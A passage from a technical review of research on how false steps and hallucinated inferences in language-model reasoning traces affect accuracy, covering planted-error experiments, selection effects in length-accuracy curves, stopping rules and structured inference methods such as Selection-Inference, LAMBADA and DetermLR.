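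All four kinds of planted text lowered accuracy, by up to 92% of its original level. Rambling lowered it least. The larger models identified unrelated reasoning almost perfectly when asked to judge it, but they often continued it when it appeared in their own trace. When the planted text was only the first tenth of an unrelated trace, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures on these short openings. In 29, the model stopped to reconsider but only rechecked details of the unrelated problem.

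Wrong solutions were the hardest to identify, because the model had to check the working or solve the problem again. They are also the closest of the four to a hallucinated inference. But each was a complete solution by a weaker model, including a final answer, so the experiment doesn't show how a single false step would affect the model.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, planted single steps instead, and nine open-weight models nearly always recovered. They cut each model's own correct trace at one of five points, and another model supplied a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. The reasoning model then continued eight times from the same point. Most models still got most of the eight right on almost every problem. Correct steps written by another model gave similar results, so the falsehood itself did little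 extra damage to accuracy.

Reasoning traces grew by 11–66% after a false fact in eight of the nine models, compared with a change of −0.3% to 14% after a correct step. The ninth, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote about five times as much in both cases. A false fact can therefore increase computation even when the model discards it.

The two studies differ in how much false text they planted, who wrote the rest of the trace, and how difficult the questions were. von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had solved. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) provides evidence on the effect of difficulty. It tested whether 15 models could recover from a passage of distracting reasoning, usually a fifth as long as a full distracting trace. Qwen3-1.7B recovered on 41% of the questions it normally solved once in eight attempts, and on 91% of those it always solved. For a 32-billion-parameter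 version of DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 25% and 53%. Both models recovered more often on easier questions, but the DeepSeek model still failed on almost half of the questions it otherwise always solved. The amount of misleading text probably also affects recovery.

### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Recovery rates for planted errors don't reliably indicate how often models recover from their own errors. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, began reasoning traces with arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6. On grade-school problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models corrected the error in the trace less than 6% of the time. In 55–78% of cases, however, the trace ended with a wrong result but the model then gave the right final answer. In one example, the trace concluded that the answer was $20, but the model correctly answered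 $18.

This rarely happened with natural errors. Phan and colleagues report that a wrong trace preceded a right answer on at most 1.9% of questions. That percentage is out of all questions, and most of them had no error to recover from. Among the grade-school problems with wrong traces, their figures imply that the models recovered on about 5–11%, still far below the rate for planted errors.

Selection probably explains why models correct planted errors more easily than their own. A planted error can fall on a problem the model finds easy, whereas its own errors cluster on problems it finds hard. For example, a model that knows a pear's density can correct a false figure more easily than if it had invented the figure because it didn't know the real one.

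Models also have trouble repairing errors they have been told about. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four open models, the largest of which was Phi-4. The models rarely noticed errors in the middle of their own traces, and they solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the experimenters pointed out where the error was. Planting an expression of low confidence did steer them away from the wrong line of reasoning.

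### Errors that the question can expose

The model can catch some planted errors using only the question. It can recalculate 3 + 4, reread that the figure was 24%, or look for the invented flight in the list. But the question doesn't give the density of a pear or a senator's college, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Consistent with this, GPT-4 recognised over 90% of its false claims about flights and factors in the snowballing experiment, but only 74% of those about senators.

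A model may also ignore a false step without detecting the error if the question contains everything it needs. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) tested models that answer questions about a given molecule. Corrupting a claim about the molecule's chemical groups in the reasoning trace barely changed the probability of the answer, but corrupting the same kind of information in the input changed it much more.

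Jia and Mu (2026) found in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that a model can reach a wrong answer even when it is able to check the error. They altered one step in reasoning chains that had led to right answers and measured how often the continuation ended in a wrong answer. Some alterations changed a number or an operation, and others negated a fact, ruled out the right option or confidently asserted a wrong option.

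| Model | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

When Jia and Mu made the same kinds of numerical changes in a harder arithmetic task, the error carried through to Gemma's answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% for school arithmetic. The model could have checked the calculation in both tasks, but it was much less able to redo the harder one. The size of the error made little difference.

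Among the exam subjects, which all had the same four-option format, errors carried through in 7.5% of cases for high-school psychology and 53.7% for "global facts". The global facts questions depend largely on knowledge that isn't in the question, so they are the closest the experiment comes to testing false recalled facts. But Gemma also knows some subjects better than others, which could also explain the difference. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare planted errors that can be checked from the question with ones that can't, matched for how often the model gets the same point right on its own.

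Some of the right answers that Jia and Mu started from may have been lucky, especially on hard tasks, and any change to the text might have made them wrong. But they found that continuations ending in a wrong answer reused more of the planted words, which suggests that the false step had an effect. The hard-reasoning figure for Gemma is probably too high. In a random sample, human annotators judged that errors had carried through in 24% of these cases, whereas the automatic labels gave 44%. The annotators' figures were 15% for the exam questions and zero for school arithmetic, so the tasks ranked in the same order.

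The DeepSeek model's rates may also be low because it could still draw on correct work in its reasoning trace. Jia and Mu altered the solution it wrote after that trace.

A model can keep reasoning from a premise it invented even when the question contradicts it. Yu and colleagues describe this in graph-colouring problems, in which connected points must get different colours. The model invents a connection and then reasons correctly from the wrong graph. They also warn that a model may repeat the false premise when it checks its own work.

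### The position of the error and the reasoning after it

Early errors generally do more harm. In Jia and Mu's experiment, 33.5% of errors carried through when planted a quarter of the way into the chain, 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three quarters. More steps can build on an early error, and less correct work comes before it. von Recum and colleagues also found that early changes did more damage, but *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) cites earlier research in which errors near the end were especially harmful. The model may have little chance to correct a late error.

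A model's chance of recovering from an error may also depend on how much of its reasoning already rests on that error. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports an experiment on failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The researchers cut each failed reasoning trace at ten points and had the model continue 16 times from each. In the traces shown, the model often succeeded from early cuts, but its success rate dropped sharply at a later point and stayed low. By then, the trace may contain several steps that agree with one another and rest on the same mistake.

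More reasoning helps only if the model uses it to recheck the step that is wrong. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, adding "But wait, let me think again" after a planted wrong solution raised accuracy by 15–34 points, but to no more than about half its normal level. A general instruction to look for mistakes had almost no effect. In a similar test on logic problems by von Recum and colleagues, the share of problems on which the model usually recovered from a single false fact was already near its maximum, so adding "Wait" after the false fact raised that share by about one point or less.

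The style of the earlier text also affects accuracy. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the trace without changing its content, expressions of doubt fell from about 15% of sentences to 8%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than it did after any false step. The models seem to continue in the confident tone of the rewritten text, so guesses stated firmly in a trace may be harder to correct than guesses marked as uncertain.

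### False statements given to more capable models

The experiments on reasoning traces mostly use open-weight models, many of them small, because outsiders usually can't edit the traces of the leading commercial models. *PHRBench* (2026) instead places the statements in the prompt. It tests 18 models on 460 questions about science and code, each paired with true and false background information. Accuracy was 7.7 points lower on average with false information than with true. GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy with true information, at 61.6%, and the largest drop, to 44.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 58.5% to 46.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 57.5% to 48.4%.

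These drops may overstate the harm, because they are measured against results with helpful true information rather than with no added information. Some of the false statements are also about the conditions of the task, and a model might reasonably accept such a statement more readily from a user than from its own reasoning. The answers were also short, averaging 45 tokens for GPT-5.2 with false information, so the models did little visible reasoning that could have corrected the errors.

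In several model families, the larger models lost more points, but they also had more right answers to lose. The smallest Qwen2.5 model lost 4.0 points and the largest lost 8.0, but both lost about 16% of their right answers. In the Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 families, the larger models also lost a greater share of their right answers. Greater ability therefore doesn't reliably protect a model from a false premise, at least when the user supplies the premise and the answer is brief.

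## Accuracy by reasoning length, and how much of the fall is a selection effect

A model that has written a false step may correct it or build on it, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to do either. To find the net effect, many researchers plot accuracy against the length of the reasoning trace. The plots often form an inverted U, with accuracy highest at a moderate length. But much of the fall in accuracy beyond that length can come from other differences between long and short traces.

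### Curves drawn from runs of different lengths

Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, had two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models answer each question ten times. They ranked the ten responses to each question by length, then calculated accuracy across questions for the shortest responses, the second-shortest, and so on. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy peaked at the fourth-shortest response for the first model and the second-shortest for the second. On MATH, which is harder, it peaked at the second-shortest for the first model and the shortest for the second. The shortest response was right on over 60% of questions for both models on both sets.

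Each question contributes one response at every rank, so hard questions can't be overrepresented at the long end of these curves. But the researchers didn't control the lengths. A run may be long because it has already gone wrong and the model keeps starting again, in which case the error causes the length. The 8,000-token limit makes this worse, because a run that reaches it before giving an answer is very long and presumably counts as wrong. Wrong responses on MATH averaged 6,100 to 6,500 tokens, compared with under 3,000 for right ones, so many of them probably hit the limit.

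*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the inverted U on only some questions. The study tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH, and grouped the questions by how often the model solved them. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions that the model solved more than 75% of the time or at most 25% of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct responses and was lower for shorter and longer ones.

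The way they scaled length could produce some of this peak by itself. For each question, they measured how far each response's length was from the average length of the right responses, in standard deviations of the right responses' lengths. If a question has only two right responses, both are always within one standard deviation of their average, while the wrong ones can be any distance from it. Right responses would then cluster in the middle even if length had nothing to do with accuracy.

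He and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model with a reward for right answers and a penalty for length. Its responses became shorter, and its accuracy improved on many of the questions it had previously solved 25–50% of the time. The researchers suggest that the longer responses contained unnecessary steps that overrode correct reasoning. However, the reward for right answers could also have raised accuracy, and a model tends to score higher when retested on questions chosen for its low scores, even without further training.

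The third curve comes from *ThinknCheck*, in which Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write a short rationale before judging whether a document supports a claim. They divided about 29,000 test cases into ten equal groups by rationale length. Balanced accuracy, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, was highest in the middle groups. With very short rationales the model accepted too many claims, often because they shared words with the document, and with very long ones it rejected too many.

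Here each group contains different claims, and Rao and colleagues warn that length does not itself cause the fall in accuracy, because harder cases lead to longer rationales. Writing a rationale helped overall. A version of the model trained to answer without one scored 57.5%, compared with 78.1% for the version that wrote one.

### Tokens are not facts

None of these studies counted inferred facts, and a longer trace doesn't necessarily contain more of them. When He and colleagues rewarded models for writing more, the traces that grew longer late in training also repeated more cycles of the same reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues found that accuracy can rise and then fall as dummy traces, which contain no facts, get longer. Rao's model is given the relevant facts, so it has less need to recall any.

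Length is also a poor measure of difficulty. In Su and colleagues' data, responses were shortest on questions that a model always got right and longest on those it always got wrong. But *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes research in which trace length often reflected how closely a problem resembled the training data rather than how complex it was. Adjusting a length curve for difficulty therefore won't necessarily remove the differences between long and short runs.

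### Comparing the answer now with the answer later

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, avoid this problem by comparing two probabilities at the same point in the same run. The commitment is the probability that the model's answer is right if it has to answer at that point. The verdict is the probability that its final answer will be right if it continues. Stopping is more accurate than continuing when the commitment is higher than the verdict.

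Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has correctly written that a pear is slightly less dense than water. If it answered now, it would be right 90% of the time (a commitment of 0.9). If it continued, it might generate a false density and change its answer, and it would be right only 70% of the time (a verdict of 0.7). Stopping would therefore make it 20 percentage points more accurate than continuing.

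Some researchers train a classifier on a model's internal activity to predict whether a run will end in the right answer. Deciding when to stop also requires knowing how likely the model is to be right if it stops now. Suppose two runs each have an even chance of ending in the right answer if they continue. If the model stopped now, it would be right three times out of four in the first run but only once in four in the second. Stopping would therefore raise accuracy in the first run and lower it in the second.

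Watching the verdict change over time doesn't solve this. An accurate forecast of the final answer already allows for any damage that further reasoning is likely to do. On average it therefore stays where it is, whether continuing helps or hurts, which makes it what mathematicians call a martingale. The commitment can drift up or down. Since the two probabilities coincide when the run ends, the gap between them at step t equals the loss still to come:

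π_t − Φ_t = −E[π_end − π_t]

where π is the commitment, Φ is the verdict, and E is the expectation given everything written up to step t.

### How average accuracy can fall although no answer changes

Researchers often draw a length curve by interrupting runs at set token counts, making the model answer, and averaging over the runs that are still going. Runs that have finished drop out of the average. Zhou, Rong and Lin split the change in such a curve between two token counts, T and a later T′, into two parts:

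- **Change within runs:** accuracy at T′ minus accuracy at T, both measured on the runs still going at T′.
- **Composition effect:** accuracy at T of the runs still going at T′, minus accuracy at T of all the runs still going at T.

The two parts always add up to the total change, because the first part subtracts the quantity that the second part starts from. Only the first part measures the effect of more reasoning on answers.

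Suppose ten runs are still going at 2,000 tokens, and seven of them would give the right answer. Five of those seven finish before 3,000 tokens, leaving two right runs and three wrong ones. The table shows what happens if no answer changes and if the model corrects one of the three wrong answers.

| | No answer changes | One wrong answer becomes right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of runs still going at 2,000 tokens | 70% (7 of 10) | 70% (7 of 10) |
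| Accuracy of runs still going at 3,000 tokens | 40% (2 of 5) | 60% (3 of 5) |
| Change within runs | 0 points | +20 points |
| Composition effect | −30 points | −30 points |
| Accuracy of all ten runs at 3,000 tokens | 70% | 80% |

The curve falls by 30 points in one case and by 10 in the other, although no run has got worse in either.

Zhou, Rong and Lin then measured both parts in six reasoning models. Each model generated one run of up to 4,096 tokens per problem. Every 512 tokens, the researchers copied the run, ended the copy's reasoning and asked for an answer, while the original continued. Most of the problems came from the harder levels of MATH-500. The table gives the changes in percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens.

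| Model | Change in the curve | Within runs | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In five of the six models, the curve of accuracy by reasoning length fell even though the underlying answers improved. The same happened with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on OlympiadBench, a harder set of problems, where it got only 48.8% right.

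Each figure for change within runs is a sum over four intervals, and each interval covers only the runs that lasted to its end, so the 20.0 points are not the improvement of one fixed group. The improvement had also tailed off by the last interval, when the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers changed by −0.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers let new runs continue to 16,384 tokens, the curve fell by another 28.6 points after 4,096 tokens. Composition accounted for −36.5 points and change within runs for +7.9, but the 95% interval for change within runs ran from −4.4 to +21.8, so the data don't rule out some harm at these lengths.

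They also sorted the finished runs by natural length, much as other researchers do. Accuracy fell by about 9 points for every additional 512 tokens in both the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. Excluding runs that reached the token limit reduced the decline to 2.4 points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger. Comparing only problems of the same official difficulty level removed less than a tenth of the original decline. The token limit may therefore distort curves like those of Su and colleagues more than question difficulty does.

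### How often continuing loses a right answer

An average improvement can hide losses in individual runs, so Zhou, Rong and Lin looked for points within the first 2,048 tokens where the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have answered correctly, regardless of how the run later ended. They found 379 such points and had the model continue four times from each. Accuracy dropped from 100% to 96.4%, a loss of 3.6 points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2).

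The measure includes only runs in which the answer was right at the start, so continuing could not raise accuracy. Because it leaves out runs in which a wrong answer later became right, it does not show the net effect of continuing.

The losses came mostly from a few problems. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer. At the 12 points whose original runs had ended wrong, only 47.9% of new continuations kept the right answer, compared with 98.0% at the other points. In a separate test with eight new runs on each of 367 problems, 3.4% of runs had a right answer early and a wrong one at the end, and ten problems accounted for 40% of these runs. So on some problems, the model repeatedly finds the right answer and then abandons it. Zhou, Rong and Lin did not establish why, so a recurring false premise is only one possible explanation.

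Many of the losses were also unfinished runs. In an earlier test of the same 12 points, 85 of 96 continuations reached the token limit, and the researchers had to force an answer. But a larger limit didn't eliminate the losses. In the runs of up to 16,384 tokens, 3.3% went from right to wrong, compared with 2.5% when the researchers cut the same runs off at 4,096.

### A false hint in the middle of a run

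Zhou, Rong and Lin ran an experiment that comes close to planting a hallucinated inference. At 90 of the points with a right answer, they inserted a sentence in the model's own voice saying that it had made an error and that a particular wrong answer was correct. Where possible, they used a wrong answer the model had given to the same problem in another run.

When the model had to answer immediately after the false hint, it was right 32.2% of the time and repeated the planted answer 64.4% of the time. When it could continue reasoning, it ended with the right answer in 93.6% of runs, almost the same as the 94.4% without the hint, and with the planted answer in 5.0%. Stopping the model right after the hint would therefore have made it much less accurate. In a companion test, the inserted sentence said there was an error but didn't offer another answer. Immediate answers were still right 91.7%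 of the time, so most of the drop in immediate accuracy came from the specific false answer rather than the expression of doubt.

More reasoning repaired the error here because the model could solve the problem again. It had solved each problem once before, and a mathematics question contains the information needed to recheck the answer, unlike a question that depends on a pear's density. The study tested only mathematics, on models with up to 8 billion parameters, so the high recovery rate may not carry over to recalled facts or to much larger models.

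### What perfect stopping would gain

Zhou, Rong and Lin used the same recorded runs to test how much accuracy a system could gain by stopping at the right time. They simulated an ideal rule that has access to the correct answer and stops each run at the first checkpoint where the model would give it, or lets the run finish if there is no such checkpoint. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model, while token use fell by 39%.

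These gains of about two points come from two extra right answers for each model, out of 110 runs for one and 80 for the other. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gain of zero or a gain of 5 points. But no practical rule could do better on the same runs and checkpoints, because it would have to work without access to the right answer.

Practical stopping rules did worse. Stopping when two consecutive checkpoints gave the same answer cut the smaller model's token use by 42%, but lowered its accuracy to 65.5%. A wrong answer can easily appear twice in a row before the model corrects it. None of the 44 versions of stopping rules that the researchers could simulate for this model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens, so the main benefit of stopping early on these problems is saving tokens. Some of these rules normally check for an answer after every reasoning step, about ten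 times as often as the recorded checkpoints allowed, so they might do better in their original form.

### Forcing longer reasoning on the same questions

Researchers can also avoid composition effects by setting the reasoning length themselves and counting every question at every length. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) did this with two 32-billion-parameter models in *When More Thinking Hurts*. If a model was about to stop early, they added "Wait" to make it continue, and they made it answer once it reached the set length. On 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-32B rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. On 198 difficult science questions, its accuracy peaked at 55.6% at 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% at 16,000.

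These results seem to be only weak evidence against the idea that the fall is a selection effect, because both declines are small. Accuracy fell by about five questions on the science set and by less than one problem on AIME. The AIME figures are also hard to reconcile with the method. The model gave one answer per problem, with no randomness, so its accuracy on 60 problems could be 55.0% or 56.7% but not 55.8%.

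Zhou, Ling and colleagues also counted how often the AIME answers changed as the length increased, and concluded that changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right from about 7,000 tokens onward. Those counts can't be correct as described. After 12,000 tokens, they list 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of 55 right answers, but the model had only about 33 to lose. Each count is also supposed to cover all changes from a given length up to 16,000 tokens, so it should shrink as the starting length increases, but the number of changes from right to wrong grows from 31 to 83.

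Their examples still show how a model can lose a right answer. In one counting problem, the model had the correct answer of 220 after 4,000 tokens. It later inferred that it might have counted some cases twice, and this hallucinated inference led it to change the answer to 198.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, provide better evidence that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy. They wrote simple questions with distracting material. One type says you have an apple and an orange, adds statements about probability, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. In one condition, the prompt told the model how much to reason. In the other, the prompt didn't specify an amount, and the researchers ranked five responses to each question by length.

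Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all of these questions correctly with little or no reasoning. Its accuracy fell to about 85–90% in both conditions when it reasoned for longer. The first condition used the same questions at every requested length, so neither harder questions nor missing runs can explain that fall. The prompts did differ in wording, however, and phrases such as "think harder" might themselves have affected accuracy.

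DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on the questions with the most distractors, but only when its reasoning length was not set in advance. On logic puzzles, the models' accuracy also fell more consistently with reasoning length under that condition. Gema and colleagues attribute this to unfocused exploration in the longest traces. The models may instead have written more when their reasoning had already gone wrong.

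Predicting students' grades comes closer to testing hallucinated inferences than the fruit questions, where the prompt supplied the distracting material. The models had to predict the grades from facts about the students' lives, without seeing any real grades. Hours of study predicted the true grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions became less accurate. The facts about each student were true, but the model made a plausible, mistaken inference about which ones mattered. Showing it examples with real grades largely corrected this. Results for other models were mixed, and Qwen3-32B's predictions improved with longer reasoning.

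Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to reveal failures, so the results don't show how common such failures are. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on standard arithmetic problems, including Shi and colleagues' set of problems with irrelevant sentences.

### Longer reasoning on questions of fact

Questions that depend on recalled facts are the most relevant here, because the model often can't recheck its premises. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of such questions without access to search. They varied the length of reasoning through the models' own settings or by adding "Wait". They told most of the models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

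For most models, accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with longer reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smaller budget often cut off their reasoning. They gained nothing more at 2,048.

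Several models gave more wrong answers when they reasoned longer. On SimpleQA, the share of all questions answered wrongly rose by about 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Most of the new errors (95.0% for gpt-oss-20b) were on questions that the model had declined to answer when it reasoned less, so longer reasoning rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one.

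This resembles a composition effect, because the set of questions that the model answers has changed. Accuracy measured only on answered questions could fall even if the model lost no right answers. But users are still harmed, because they now get a false answer where the model previously admitted it didn't know. Two models made fewer errors with longer reasoning, mainly because they answered fewer questions. For Grok-3 mini on SimpleQA, 93.1% of the errors that disappeared became refusals to answer.

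Training for reasoning has a similar effect. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary models with versions trained to write long reasoning traces. On two sets of factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B declined to answer 1,136 times and its reasoning version 102 times. Accuracy on SimpleQA was about 6% for both. The two versions differ in training as well as in the length of their responses, so this doesn't show that writing more made the model decline less often.

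Zhao, Hooi and Ng explain the flat accuracy with an argument from information theory. If a fact such as a birthday can't be worked out from the question, further computation can't add information about it that the model doesn't already hold. But a model may not retrieve everything it holds at the first attempt, and Gekhman and colleagues found that switching reasoning on did improve recall. The two results are consistent if a short trace recovers most of what the model can retrieve and a longer one adds little.

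The traces of gpt-oss-20b suggest how false facts might lead it to answer. In one example, it was asked for the year a researcher received an honour. With little reasoning, it considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. With more, it started with "maybe in 2005", appealed to the researcher's CV and a list on a website, neither of which it could see, and became fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. Zhao, Hooi and Ng call this confirmation bias, since the model generated support for a guess it had already made.

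They add that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort, and conclude that it appears earlier with more reasoning. Measured in tokens, it probably appears later: if the longer traces were about eight times as long, 17.2% of one would be about three times as many tokens as 45.7% of a short one. The wrong answers also recurred more often in longer traces, but a longer trace has more room for repetition. Researchers could test whether the invented support changes the model's decision to answer by interrupting these runs before and after the support appears, as Zhou, Rong and Lin did in mathematics.

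## Methods that restrict which inferences are made

Several methods control which statements a model may use as premises, and in what order, before anyone checks whether the results are true. gpt-oss-20b had no such restrictions when it supported its guess by citing a CV it couldn't see. If these restrictions make harmful falsehoods rarer (a lower v in the illustrative formula), the model can write more facts before accuracy falls.

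Researchers have tested these methods mostly on logic puzzles that supply every fact and rule. Here is a small one:

- **Facts:** The pear is in water. The pear is pithy. The pear is green.
- **Rules:** A pithy pear is less dense than water. Anything that is in water and less dense than water floats. A green pear is sour. A sour pear is good for cooking.
- **Question:** Does the pear float?

### Forward and backward chaining

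Forward chaining starts from the facts and derives whatever follows from them. In this puzzle, it derives that the pear is less dense than water, floats, is sour and is good for cooking. The last two facts are irrelevant to the question. Each new fact can trigger further rules, so a large puzzle can produce many irrelevant facts before the answer appears.

Backward chaining starts from the question and derives only what is needed to answer it. Only one rule lets us conclude that something floats, and it requires the thing to be in water and less dense than water. The puzzle states that the pear is in water. Its density isn't stated, but another rule lets us infer that the pear is less dense than water if it is pithy, and the puzzle states that it is. We can therefore conclude that the pear floats without making any inferences about its colour or taste.

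Both directions give correct answers if every step is correct. But a language model can pick the wrong rule, misapply the right one or make up a fact at any step, so each unnecessary step adds another chance of error.

### Choosing premises from a list

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) splits each step of forward chaining in two. In the selection step, the model reads the question and picks a few statements from the list. In the inference step, it reads only those statements and writes one new fact. The program adds this fact to the list and repeats both steps a fixed number of times. The last fact is the answer. For the pear, the model might first select "The pear is pithy" and the rule about pithy pears, and infer that the pear is less dense than water. It could then select this new fact along with "The pear is in water" and the rule about floating, and infer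 that the pear floats.

When Creswell and colleagues let the model write out its selection freely, it often made up facts. They therefore had it score each statement on the list and took the highest-scoring one, so it could not invent premises. The inference step isn't given the question, so the model can't tailor the new fact to a particular answer. But it can still draw a wrong conclusion from true premises, which is then added to the list. A follow-up, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), also restricts selection to statements on the list.

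Across ten tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 58.75% of questions correctly with this method and 41.32% with chain-of-thought prompting. A model forty times larger answered 44.03% correctly. The chain-of-thought prompts contained the same worked examples, so the gain probably came from splitting the steps.

The model could still derive facts that were useless or already on the list. *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examined this on ProofWriter, a widely used set of artificial puzzles that take up to five steps to solve. It looked at cases where a proof existed but Selection-Inference answered "unknown" after five inferences. Only 29% of these cases had no redundant inferences, and in 7% all five inferences were identical. These figures cover only failures, and they measure repetition rather than falsehood. Repeating a true fact does no direct harm, but it uses up one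 of a fixed number of steps.

On another set of puzzles, PrOntoQA, later inferences were less likely than earlier ones to belong to the proof. Kazemi and colleagues attribute this to the growing list of statements to choose from. But they again counted only failed attempts. Once an attempt makes an inference outside the proof, it may never return to it, so later inferences could look worse even if the length of the list had no effect.

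### Working back from the question

LAMBADA, the method that Kazemi and colleagues propose, uses backward chaining. A program controls the search and gives a language model four kinds of task:

1. **Fact check:** look for a stated fact that proves or disproves the current goal, such as "the pear floats".
2. **Rule selection:** if there is none, find the rules whose conclusion matches the goal.
3. **Goal decomposition:** turn the conditions of a matching rule into new goals, and start again with each of them.
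4. **Sign agreement:** once the conditions are proved, check whether the rule supports the goal or its opposite. If the rule's conclusion were "does not float", the same proof would disprove the goal.

The program tries shorter rules first and stops at a set depth. If no rule leads to a proof, the answer is "unknown".

On the ProofWriter puzzles that took up to five steps, LAMBADA's accuracy was, in relative terms, 44% higher than chain-of-thought prompting's and 56% higher than Selection-Inference's. On the longest PrOntoQA puzzles, the differences were 37% and 113%. All three methods used the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model.

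The methods differed even more in the quality of their proofs. Kazemi and colleagues found that LAMBADA's proofs were mostly correct, but that only 28% of the 50 chain-of-thought proofs they read were, even though all 50 had reached the right answer. The most common fault, in 48% of the examples, was a made-up fact or rule. In one puzzle, the model had to work out whether the bear likes the cow. It wrongly included this among the given facts and concluded that it was true.

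The gain from working backward seems to depend on having a program that allows only one kind of step at a time. When Kazemi and colleagues instead had the model write a whole backward proof in a single reply, its answers were about as accurate as when it wrote a forward proof, but far fewer of the proofs were correct.

Restricting inferences can also exclude useful ones. When LAMBADA labeled a claim proved or disproved, it was usually right, but it labeled some claims that had a proof "unknown". Rule selection was the least accurate of the four tasks. If the model overlooks the only rule about floating, later steps cannot correct the omission.

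### Putting the premises in order

*DetermLR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses forward chaining but is designed to start from the most useful premises. The model first sorts the premises into two groups. Determinate premises are simple statements that bear directly on the question, such as "the pear is pithy". Indeterminate premises, such as "if" and "either/or" statements, must be combined with other statements before the model can draw a conclusion from them. The model then picks the most relevant determinate premise, finds other premises likely to combine with it, and derives a new statement.

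Before keeping a new statement, the model checks that it follows from the premises, helps to answer the question and isn't a repeat. "The pear is sour" follows from the premises but wouldn't help to answer the question. A memory records accepted statements and failed attempts, and the model consults it in later steps.

With GPT-4, DetermLR solved 79.2% of the ProofWriter puzzles, compared with 72.0% for LAMBADA, 70.7% for Selection-Inference and 67.4% for chain-of-thought prompting. Choosing premises at random instead of by relevance lowered its accuracy to 72.3% and raised the average number of steps from 14.6 to 17.2. Removing the memory lowered accuracy more, to 68.3%. The memory also mattered more than the choice of premises on the other three datasets tested, so restriction accounts for only part of the gain.

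Sun, Xu and colleagues also varied the number of new determinate premises that the model had to derive before answering. As this number increased, accuracy rose and then levelled off, but the number of attempts kept growing, so they chose four. By contrast, T5's accuracy on QASC began to decline when GPT-3 supplied more than 20 statements.

The difference has several possible causes. DetermLR combines premises from the puzzle, whereas GPT-3 wrote its statements from memory. DetermLR's check also removes some false statements and repeats before they can affect the answer. The curve includes only the premises that passed this check, and each one took about 2.2 steps to obtain on ProofWriter. Sun and colleagues didn't test the method without the check, so their results don't show that restriction alone keeps the curve flat. Accuracy might also fall with more premises than they tried.

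He and Roy (2025), in *LogicTree*, provide better evidence about the order of inferences. Their method starts from one stated fact at a time and builds a tree of what follows from it:

1. **Forward selection:** the model picks every rule whose conditions the current fact meets, fully or in part.
2. **Derivation:** it applies one of these rules and writes at most one new fact.
3. **Backward selection:** if the rule has another condition, the model looks for the missing fact among all those stated or derived so far, then tries the derivation again.
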